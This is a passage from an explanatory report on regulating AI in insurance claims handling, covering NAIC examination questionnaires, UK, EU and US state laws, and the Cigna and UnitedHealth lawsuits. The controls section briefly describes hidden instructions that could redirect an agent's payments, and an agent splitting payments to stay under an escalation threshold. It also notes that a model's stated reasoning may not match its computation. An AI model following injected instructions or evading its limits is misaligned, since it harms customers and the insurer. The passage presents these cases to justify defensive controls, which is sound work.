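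By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the Bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The general laws on claims also apply in the remaining states, some of which, including New York and Colorado, have issued their own AI guidance or rules.

The document suits insurers' associations well because it leaves the choice of methods to the insurer and adds no new offence. But an insurer can write an excellent programme that its claims department never follows, and state examiners had no common set of questions for finding this out. Regulators also considered a model law on AI, which would bind insurers in any state that enacted it. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) records a discussion of next steps on such a law in September 2025, but the project that advanced in 2026 was a questionnaire.

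### The Evaluation Tool and its pilot

In 2026, the NAIC renamed the questionnaire from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. State examiners can use it within the examinations they already carry out. Market conduct examinations cover how an insurer treats its customers, and financial examinations assess whether it will be able to pay them. The questionnaire has four parts, called exhibits.

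| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What the burst pipe insurer would report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number and uses of its AI systems in each area of business | An agent in claims that directly affects customers |
| B | Its AI programme, as a narrative or a checklist | Who answers for the agent, and how staff find its errors |
| C | Details of its high-risk models | How it tested the agent |
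| D | The data that its models use | Photographs, plumbers' reports and policy records |

Examiners may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI. Exhibit B covers control lag in the most detail. In the narrative version of the August draft, regulators ask whether a person is in the loop, whether the system handles high volumes, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The question about staff helps an examiner judge whether the insurer has a workable fallback. Regulators also ask how the insurer assesses a system's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed.

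NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) names ten states that agreed to try the questions: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The states began work in March and met almost weekly to compare experiences. Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions. NAIC (2026) materials for a July meeting show that some states had not yet sent any inquiries because they were waiting for their examinations to begin.

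This flexibility limited the work for the states, but it makes the answers hard to compare, because an insurer in Florida may have answered different questions from one in Iowa. Regulators also wanted to learn only whether the questions helped insurers explain their governance and helped examiners understand it, so even a successful pilot would not show whether the insurers' controls work.

Regulators planned to apply what they learned to a series of drafts. Version 5.0, which the working group took up at the end of August, clarified terms such as "materiality" and "direct consumer impact". Version 6.0 followed in the autumn, with a 14-day comment period that closed on 30 October and drew more than 20 letters. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the working group planned to put version 7.0 forward for adoption at the NAIC's autumn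 national meeting, which took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026). The Legal 500 article is dated 18 November but still describes adoption as a plan, so it does not establish that the vote took place. Even after adoption, each state's examiners could choose whether to use the exhibits.

### The associations' objections and the regulators' replies

Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade associations heavily criticised the tool before the pilot began. Regulators went ahead with the pilot but engaged with the criticism. Dzurec's *Wrapping Up the Year at the Fall NAIC Meeting* describes the working group going through the comments line by line in December 2025. The NAIC's draft from that period still has the editors' notes in its margins, which show who asked for what.

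One objection was that examiners' questions can become rules in practice. If an examiner asks every insurer for a board report on AI, insurers will start producing one whether or not the law requires it. Regulators were adding a disclaimer on this point to the instructions for Exhibit B, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), which represents home and motor insurers among others, suggested an edit to those instructions. By version 5.0, the instructions stated that the questions were not intended to create new requirements for an insurer's AI programme.

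That protects an insurer in a legal dispute, but the questions will probably still change what insurers do. The Legal 500 article itself advises insurers to gather evidence of meaningful human review, because the Supplement will shape what examiners expect to see. Such changes can be good or bad, depending on the question. For example, an insurer that starts recording how often its handlers reverse the agent, because an examiner might ask, gains a useful control.

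Duplication is a stronger complaint. An insurer that sells policies in 30 states could receive 30 versions of the same questionnaire. Regulators answer that an insurer can point to information it has already given to any state's insurance department, and an examiner may accept it if it is still current. Under version 7.0, an insurer that already keeps an inventory of its AI systems can also ask whether the examiner will accept it in place of Exhibit A. Both concessions require the examiner's agreement, so a state can still insist on separate answers.

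States may also add their own projects, and insurers that dislike a common questionnaire may dislike a different one from each state even more. NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards* (2026) describes a survey and a public workshop, set for 15 December, that will inform future AI policy in California.

Much of the argument over burden concerned generalised linear models (GLMs), statistical formulas that estimate how factors such as a driver's age affect the chance of a claim. Insurers told regulators that a model's openness and stability matter more than its label. Version 7.0 lets regulators leave out some or all GLMs and other predictive models, including rule-based systems, on the grounds that examiners already see them when insurers file their prices. This is sensible, because a fixed pricing formula doesn't misread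 a plumber's report as the claims agent could, and listing such formulas leaves less time to examine the agent. The associations wanted the exclusion to be automatic, but regulators kept it discretionary.

Regulators made other cuts that save insurers work. They limited Exhibit D to data used in high-risk models and dropped a request for a detailed list of experts from the Exhibit B checklist. They also removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", in which an apparently neutral fact, such as a postcode, stands in for a protected characteristic, such as race. Industry groups had opposed that question. Removing it is worse for customers than dropping the list of experts, because examiners now have no standard prompt to ask about a well-known way that unfair discrimination arises.

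The Model Bulletin defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a customer in a way that violates regulatory standards. Insurers wanted the same limit in the Supplement, but regulators left it out of version 7.0. The insurers fear that a lawful rise in premiums will count as an adverse outcome. Their objection to the label is fair, but the narrower definition would make an examiner's work harder, because nobody can know whether the refusal of the burst pipe claim violated the law until somebody has looked at the file. An insurer could also leave the refusal out of its answers simply by assuming that the agent was right.

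Insurers also objected that questions about unsanctioned AI and general-purpose assistants could cover routine office tools. Regulators kept the questions, perhaps because those tools include chatbots into which an employee could paste a customer's medical report. APRA found that staff at Australian firms were using AI outside approved controls.

Confidentiality matters to insurers because their answers could reveal how a fraud model works or give a competitor a list of their systems. Under the drafts, regulators are to keep answers confidential under the law of the requesting state and cite the legal authority for each request. This should reassure insurers in a formal examination, but less so when a questionnaire is sent outside one, because the protection then depends on which other law the state relies on.

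By November the argument had calmed. The Legal 500 article describes the industry's reaction to the proposed changes as generally positive. The article is a guide for insurers, though, and consumer groups might view the same concessions less favorably.

### AM Best on how much governance a system needs

In a presentation to the working group, Imsirovic proposed five factors for deciding which systems deserve the effort: how important the decision is, how much the system can do on its own, how hard its results are for the insurer to explain, how quickly it can change, and how much the insurer depends on a supplier. He argued that governance should become stronger as any of these increases, and that insurers cannot judge the stakes from labels such as "predictive" or "agentic".

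His examples show that the controls a system needs depend on both its impact and its autonomy. A research assistant for underwriters can do only limited harm, because a person remains close to the work. A tool that summarises claims for handlers also only assists, but its summaries can change decisions, so the handler needs enough time, information and authority to question them. An agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies needs clear limits, a log and a way to undo mistakes. Systems that act alone on important matters, such as an agent that pays claims, need the most demanding controls.

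This gives some support to insurers' view that a rule for all "AI" would waste effort, and it fits the proportionality in the Model Bulletin. AM Best also has a commercial interest in telling strong insurers from weak ones. If rating agencies began marking down insurers for poor AI governance, market pressure would partly substitute for regulation. That has not happened yet. Imsirovic said the presentation was for discussion and did not change how AM Best rates companies.

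Elsewhere in his presentation he was more critical of insurers. He described a pattern in which a pilot works, more staff start to use the tool, and the company realises only later that the process around it never caught up. This is control lag, and it can develop even when an insurer breaks no rule at any step. He considered redesigning work processes one of the areas where insurers most need to improve.

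He also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its use. An insurer can keep the same language model and still change the risk by giving it more computing power, better tools or wider permissions. He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Letting the models process ten times as much text improved their performance by 59%, with no retraining. He also cited a review by the institute and the Bank of England of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents. Tools that change something in another system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65% in 16 months. The review covered developers in general, so it doesn't show how many insurers use such tools, but it does show why last year's risk assessment may no longer describe the system in use.

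Commissioner Doug Ommen of Iowa asked whether insurers were writing their procedures down. Imsirovic replied that he had learned most of what he knew from conversation and had not seen much documentation. When he asked about governance, the most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information, so his account is one analyst's impression. He also said that agents were still mostly in early pilots, which makes the limited documentation for them less alarming.

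### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, has said that it does not plan separate rules for AI, a position close to the one insurers favour. Its insurance rules already require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and forbid them to reject claims unreasonably. The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they succeed. An insurer that can't tell whether its AI agent refuses valid leak claims would have trouble meeting that duty, although the rule does not mention agents.

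The FCA also relies on personal accountability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can take action against her personally if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The head of claims at the hypothetical insurer therefore has a personal reason to ask for test results before she lets the agent send refusals. But she can't inspect a language model's reasoning, and she may not know how many tests, or how large a daily sample, the FCA would consider reasonable.

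In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how the consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers should do to meet their obligations. The committee was mostly asking for clarity about existing law, so its criticism weakens the case for existing rules less than it might seem to.

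Later that month the FCA opened a review of how AI could change retail financial services over the longer term, including what that would mean for regulators. It has also run AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms test AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support. The scheme gives the FCA a closer view than a questionnaire would, but only of firms that apply to join, which are unlikely to have the weakest controls.

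### What insurers would have to show

The case for existing rules depends on whether firms apply them. A ban on unreasonable refusals helps the customer with the burst pipe only if somebody can find out that the insurer refused her claim unreasonably. APRA found that few Australian financial firms had put working governance in place, which weakens the insurers' argument.

Imsirovic suggested that an insurer making this case should be able to show what it did when monitoring found a problem, and give an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. A dashboard that never leads to action is weak evidence. Under similar guidance in Version 7.0 of the Supplement, regulators would consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision and are qualified to judge the tool, and whether figures such as override rates show that the review works. However,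 regulators rejected proposals for a formal standard of evidence and left examiners to follow their existing handbooks when deciding whether an insurer's word is enough.

For the hypothetical insurer, good evidence would be the records from the week its supplier updated the language model. They would include the supplier's notice, the failed test on leak claims, the name of the manager who stopped the refusals, and a list of the customers the insurer later paid. An insurer with such records could fairly argue that a further AI examination would add little.

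Trade associations could make the same case for the industry by publishing totals from their members, such as how many AI-assisted refusals their staff reviewed in a year and how many they reversed. These totals would not reveal any company's models. They would need careful interpretation, because a low reversal rate can mean either that the agent is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever it recommends.

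## The case for requiring a human decision

Physicians' groups, patient advocates and many legislators think records of overturned refusals come too late to help the customer. They want a qualified person to make every adverse decision. In June 2023 the American Medical Association called for closer oversight of insurers' automated reviews, including whether a doctor examines the patient's record before a refusal. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, the best-known law on the subject.

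Advocates want a person to review refusals because the insurer has least reason to check them. If the burst pipe agent pays too much, the insurer loses money and has good reason to find out why, but if the agent wrongly refuses the claim, the insurer keeps €3,950 and the customer pays for her own kitchen.

The argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than software. An insurer could still let its agent approve claims at any hour, so customers with straightforward claims would not wait any longer. If the hypothetical insurer's agent proposes to refuse 5% of its 10,000 daily claims, and a handler spends 15 minutes on each of those 500 files, the work takes 125 hours a day and requires about 17 full-time handlers. That is a quarter of the staff needed to spend three minutes on every file.

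A qualified person can also do things that the agent's process may leave out, such as phoning the plumber. A doctor who refuses treatment has a licence she could lose, and a patient can ask her what she read. These advantages disappear if the person only signs what the software proposes, as former employees say happened at Cigna.

### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, built a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") more than a decade ago. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna listed the illnesses for which it accepted each test or treatment. If a claim paired a test or treatment with an illness not listed for it, the software marked the claim for refusal. A medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, then signed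 the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. PxDx applied fixed rules and was much simpler than an AI agent.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a file, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, and Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared.

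Former executives said this saved money because a refusal normally went through a nurse and then a doctor, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Many small claims had therefore been cheaper to pay. The expense of human review had protected customers with small claims, although nobody had designed it as a control. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it went ahead. Another Cigna document predicted that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

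Some of these refusals may have been right. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that it was meant to catch unnecessary or even harmful care. But checking claims against a list leaves out the patient's circumstances. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a Maryland man's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor's decision complicates the case for human review, because a person considered the man's records and still got it wrong.

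Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because its reviews take place after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes an earlier court filing in which Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how and when it uses PxDx.

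The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in federal court in California in July 2023. The customers allege that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, but that PxDx made it. Cigna argued that doctors did decide, because they used the system. The judge rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that, under the plan's wording, an algorithm's decision does not become a medical director's decision merely because the director "pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

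This is the clearest statement by a court that a signature may not amount to a decision, but the court did not find that Cigna broke the law. As Courthouse News explains, a judge at this stage decides only whether the customers have stated a plausible claim. The judge assumed that most of their allegations were true. *Judge Allows Insureds' ERISA, UCL Claims Against Cigna* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that claims under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law could go ahead.

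The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the customers had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six customers lost their remaining claims because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had never handled their files, and they had no evidence to the contrary. One was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Customers usually can't tell what kind of process refused their claims, which makes a right to a human decision difficult to enforce.

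By August 2026 two customers remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers for both sides asked the judge to give the customers until 29 October to file their arguments for suing on behalf of a class. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action against Cigna, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

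### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second dispute concerns a predictive model whose role is less obvious. naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. naviHealth's model, nH Predict, uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long a new patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much the patient will recover and what help they will need at home.

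Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*). They allege that the company used nH Predict instead of doctors to refuse further care, although its policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians made such decisions.

UnitedHealth Group answers in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors refuse care. naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors. The doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's records and, according to the company, do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the predictions to plan for a patient's return home and to help decide when to review whether she still needs to stay.

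The review dates matter even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate. Suppose the model predicts a stay of 16 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16 and a doctor decides that the patient no longer qualifies. If the review had been on day 25, she might have had nine more days of cover. The model would have influenced when her care ended, even though a doctor made the decision. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement. A law that covers only who signs the refusal would not reveal how often coordinators depart from the prediction.

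In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith because these depend on what UnitedHealth had promised in its documents. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires the company to disclose how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its AI review board's documents on the model and records of how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

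That order cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is a good reason to examine the documents. But UnitedHealth took on a new contractor and a new model at the same time, so the figure doesn't separate the model's effect from that of the contractor's staff and procedures.

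Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a "filed-rate" defence, by which a company can resist damages based on prices it has filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth wanted to add it because the patients say they paid too much for their insurance. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company raised the defence too late. If the court accepts that the patients overpaid because they did not receive the human review they had paid for, they might recover part of their premiums without proving that each refusal was medically wrong.

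Both cases rely heavily on promises the insurers wrote themselves. An insurer could remove such a promise from next year's policy, which is one reason advocates want the duty in a statute.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of about 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. That inference is invalid because people who appeal are not a random sample of everyone refused.

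ProPublica reported in 2023 that customers in Cigna's own Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for treatment, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Of every 1,000 refusals, then, about 200 were appealed and 160 overturned. Nobody re-examined the other 800, so these figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 16%, if all 800 were correct, to 96%, if all were wrong.

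Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would make the error rate higher among appealed refusals than among the rest. But very ill patients may have strong cases and lack the energy to appeal. An overturned refusal may also have been reasonable when the insurer made it, if the doctor didn't send a necessary test result until the appeal. And an upheld refusal can be wrong, as the vitamin D case shows.

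Appeals are often rare. Rogin, reporting for PBS News Hour, cited federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have revealed errors in only about 0.2% of the refusals. An insurer therefore can't use a small number of appeals as proof that its system is accurate.

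Independent doctors would have to review a random sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones, with the full records to estimate the error rate. But the advocates can make their case without that estimate if appeals reach too few customers to correct most wrong refusals. The figures support this claim unless wrong refusals are very rare.

### The American laws

When ProPublica published its report, California law already allowed only people to refuse care on medical grounds. Under section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. The Cigna customers rely on this provision, though it didn't specify what the professional had to read before refusing a request.

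SB 1120, in force since January 2025, closes much of that gap. A health insurer's AI tool may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool must also use information about the individual patient, so a prediction drawn only from similar past patients would not comply. State regulators may inspect the tool, and the insurer must review its performance periodically.

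Other states followed with different wording. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars companies that review medical treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but allows one for administrative support and fraud detection. Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, resembles California's law. Nebraska's LB 77, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits only the use of an AI algorithm as the sole basis for refusing care. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal based on medical necessity individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

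These laws cover health insurance, so they would not help the customer with the burst pipe, whose claim depends on a plumber's report. A 2025 Florida bill would have required a qualified person to decide refusals in other kinds of insurance too, and to analyse the claim independently of the AI. It failed, and legislators introduced a similar bill for the 2026 session. The NAIC's Model Bulletin covers all insurers in the states that have adopted it, but does not require a person to decide refusals.

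Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national standard to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, even a federal statute doesn't displace state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance.

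Older federal laws limit what the states can do. State insurance rules generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Most Americans with health coverage through an employer are in such plans. States also have little power over Medicare Advantage, as the *Lokken* ruling shows. Medicare has its own rule, which requires a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise to review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's care.

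### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't require a person to make each decision. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

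The duty applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's insurance entry, in Annex III, covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it leaves out claims handling even in health insurance. On that wording, an agent that only decides whether to pay for a cancer patient's treatment is not high-risk, even though a model that raises her premium by 3% is. One reason to concentrate on prices is that a bad risk score can keep someone from getting insurance at all. But an advocate of human decisions would say that the Act should also cover claims, because that is when customers most need their policies.

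Insurers also have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. Its high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including insurance.

Data-protection law is more useful to the burst pipe customer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers every kind of insurance. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing her €3,950 claim under the contract would probably have such an effect. The insurer may still automate the decision if this is necessary for the contract, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract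 or her consent, she can give her side, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as medical records.

The right has two weaknesses. A customer usually has to ask for human intervention, so the right does little for people who would never appeal. And because Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, an insurer has a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud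 score that claims handlers nearly always follow might also count as an automated decision.

The safeguard may weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. The UK relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 for decisions that don't use sensitive data, but defined a decision in the law as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

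### Who decides, what they read and whether a signature is enough

| Law | Who must decide | What that person must consider | Would a signature alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The treating doctor's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | No |
| Texas SB 815 | Not an automated system, even in part | Not specified in the AI provision | Not if software in fact made the decision |
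| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director | Enough for an individual review and independent judgement, with no list of documents | No |
| Nebraska LB 77 | The AI rule names nobody | Something besides the algorithm's output | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody for each decision, but trained people must oversee the system | Enough to interpret and, if necessary, reverse the output | No, but approval of each decision isn't required |
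| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, unless an exception applies | All relevant data, according to regulators' guidance | No, according to the same guidance |

California's wording is the most useful to a patient because an examiner can check it. If the insurer's records show that the doctor never opened the medical history, she didn't consider it. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is harder to verify because such judgement may leave no record. Texas has the strictest wording, but it leaves open whether software makes part of the decision when it selects the pages a doctor reads.

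None of the American laws in the table sets a minimum time per file. A minimum would be easy to audit, but it would waste time on simple cases and might tempt doctors to leave a file open while they did something else.

### The objection that people will only sign

Critics of these laws argue that insurers will pay people to sign off on decisions and customers will get little protection. Muney told ProPublica that manually reviewing each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. If a doctor works 320 hours in two months, 25,000 hours of review would take about 78 doctors, which supports his point about staffing. That expense gives insurers a strong reason to shorten the reviews, and automation bias may lead even a conscientious reviewer to accept what the software proposes.

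A nominal review can also be worse than no review. A patient who receives a letter with a doctor's name on it may assume that someone has weighed the evidence, and so give up sooner than if she knew the insurer had used a list of codes to refuse her claim. The doctor becomes the obvious person to blame for a process that managers designed and measured by speed.

Advocates reply that this is an argument for better laws, because a rule can require reviewers to open particular documents and insurers to log that they did. They can also point out that Cigna's customers have a case over its 1.2-second reviews only because their plans and California law called for a person's decision. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were truly "rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with that state's law.

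The reply is convincing about legal responsibility but less so about enforcement, because a duty to read the file will do little if no examiner asks for the logs. According to ProPublica, many states already required a doctor's review while Cigna was using PxDx, and the practice lasted more than a decade before journalists obtained the internal records.

The advocates' last argument is that human review makes refusals more expensive, which holds even if reviewers catch few errors. At an assumed $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs five cents, so almost any refusal saves money. Fifteen minutes costs $37.50, still well below the $135 Cigna expected to save on each nerve test. Only the full process with a nurse and a doctor, at a few hundred dollars per refusal, would have made paying for the test cheaper than refusing it.

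## The case for controls built into the system

A handler who spends 15 minutes on each proposed refusal may catch a wrong one, but she never sees most of what the agent does. In the burst pipe example, the agent also opens files, looks up prices and sends instructions to the payment system. If the agent handles 10,000 claims a day with six steps each, and a person spends one minute approving each step, the approvals take 1,000 hours a day, which is the work of about 133 full-time handlers. The insurer then has little reason to use an agent. People who favour built-in controls conclude that software should enforce limits on every action, and that staff should write those limits and decide the exceptions.

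Speed is part of their argument. An agent that works around the clock decides roughly 417 claims an hour. If a supervisor notices a bad payment at nine in the morning but doesn't find someone who can stop the agent until noon, the agent will have made about 1,250 more decisions. A payment limit blocks the first excessive payment, even when no supervisor is on duty.

An agent that handles ten times as many claims at the staff's old error rate makes ten times as many errors. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), guidance from Australia's Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, calls this the "volume amplification problem". It argues that human review of every output is often impractical at high volume. Such review can also create a false sense of oversight if reviewers lack the time, information or expertise to judge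 what they approve. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

The case for built-in controls applies whether or not insurers trust the AI. Insurers already limit how much a junior claims handler can pay without a second signature, even if her judgement is good.

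### Eight limits on one claims agent

The hypothetical insurer could start by giving the agent its own login, so that the records show whether a person or the agent took each action. It could also limit the agent to one customer's file while her claim is open, which protects other customers' data, and block it from changing bank details, which defeats hidden instructions to redirect a payment. But the agent has to read the plumber's report to do its job, and these restrictions don't stop it from misreading it.

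A payment limit of €5,000 per claim belongs in the payment system, which would reject any instruction from the agent to pay more. That limit isn't enough, because a fraudster who can fool the agent could submit 40 false claims for €4,900 each and collect €196,000. The insurer also needs limits on the agent's total payments per hour and on the number of payments to one account. These limits contain fraud and overpayment, but they don't catch any errors in the insurer's favour. An offer of €2,900 for a €4,200 repair is within the limits, and so is a refusal, which pays nothing.

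Fixed rules suit conditions that an ordinary program can check, such as whether the policy was in force on the date of the loss. The program runs outside the agent and blocks any payment or letter that doesn't meet the conditions. An attacker's wording may lead a language model to make an exception, but it can't change the result of comparing two dates. Fixed rules can also protect customers. If the letter system rejects any refusal without a handler's approval code, the insurer has built in the human decision that patient advocates want the law to require. Fixed rules fail when the facts they are given are false, as when the agent records a sudden leak as long-standing, and they can't deal with situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee.

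The insurer should apply its €5,000 escalation threshold to the total for the whole claim. Otherwise an agent trained to finish claims without help might split an €8,000 repair into two payments of €4,000. Thresholds miss errors that look ordinary. The burst pipe claim is under €5,000, so it reaches a handler only if the insurer also escalates refusals or conflicting evidence.

Action logs should come from the software that carries out each step, because an agent's own account of its reasons is weak evidence. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute caution that a language model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. A log doesn't prevent errors, and it helps the insurer find wrongly refused customers only after somebody suspects a fault.

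When a trigger is met, such as a five-point rise in leak refusals, automatic suspension can remove only the agent's power to refuse those claims. Managers can accept this more easily than a complete shutdown, because at most 200 leak claims a day go to staff while the agent continues with the rest. Suspension catches sudden changes, such as the one after the supplier's Monday update. It would miss an agent that had misread corrosion since its first day, unless the insurer compared the agent's refusal rate with the handlers' earlier rate. It would also miss a fault that caused as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals, because the refusal rate would stay the same.

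In a staged release, the agent first makes recommendations while handlers decide. The insurer then lets it decide perhaps 5% of claims and gradually raises that share. At the 5% stage, or 500 claims a day, the misreading of corrosion would wrongly refuse one customer a day. If nobody noticed for ten days, it would harm ten people instead of the 200 it would harm at full volume. Small stages are poor at revealing rare errors, since a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 claims would take 20 days on average to appear. A staged release also doesn't protect against a supplier's later update unless the insurer controls which version it runs.

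Reversal is easier if the insurer plans for it. It could hold the first payment to a new bank account for a day, which leaves time to cancel, and keep refused claims open for a month so that a handler can reverse a refusal without a formal appeal. Holding payments inconveniences honest customers, so it makes most sense for payments that would be hard to recover. Reversal can't restore evidence that a customer has thrown away.

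A wrong refusal can pass the access controls and payment limits without triggering an alert, so the insurer has to add limits on refusals.

### The Australian guidance

The Australian guidance, published in September 2026, covers financial firms generally and fits into their existing risk management. The institutes based it on their own expertise, desk research, a survey and a workshop with 15 practitioners from banks, insurers and pension funds. They disclose that they have advised some of the organisations they discuss. They didn't test the recommended controls, so the guidance is informed advice and doesn't show how many errors the controls prevent.

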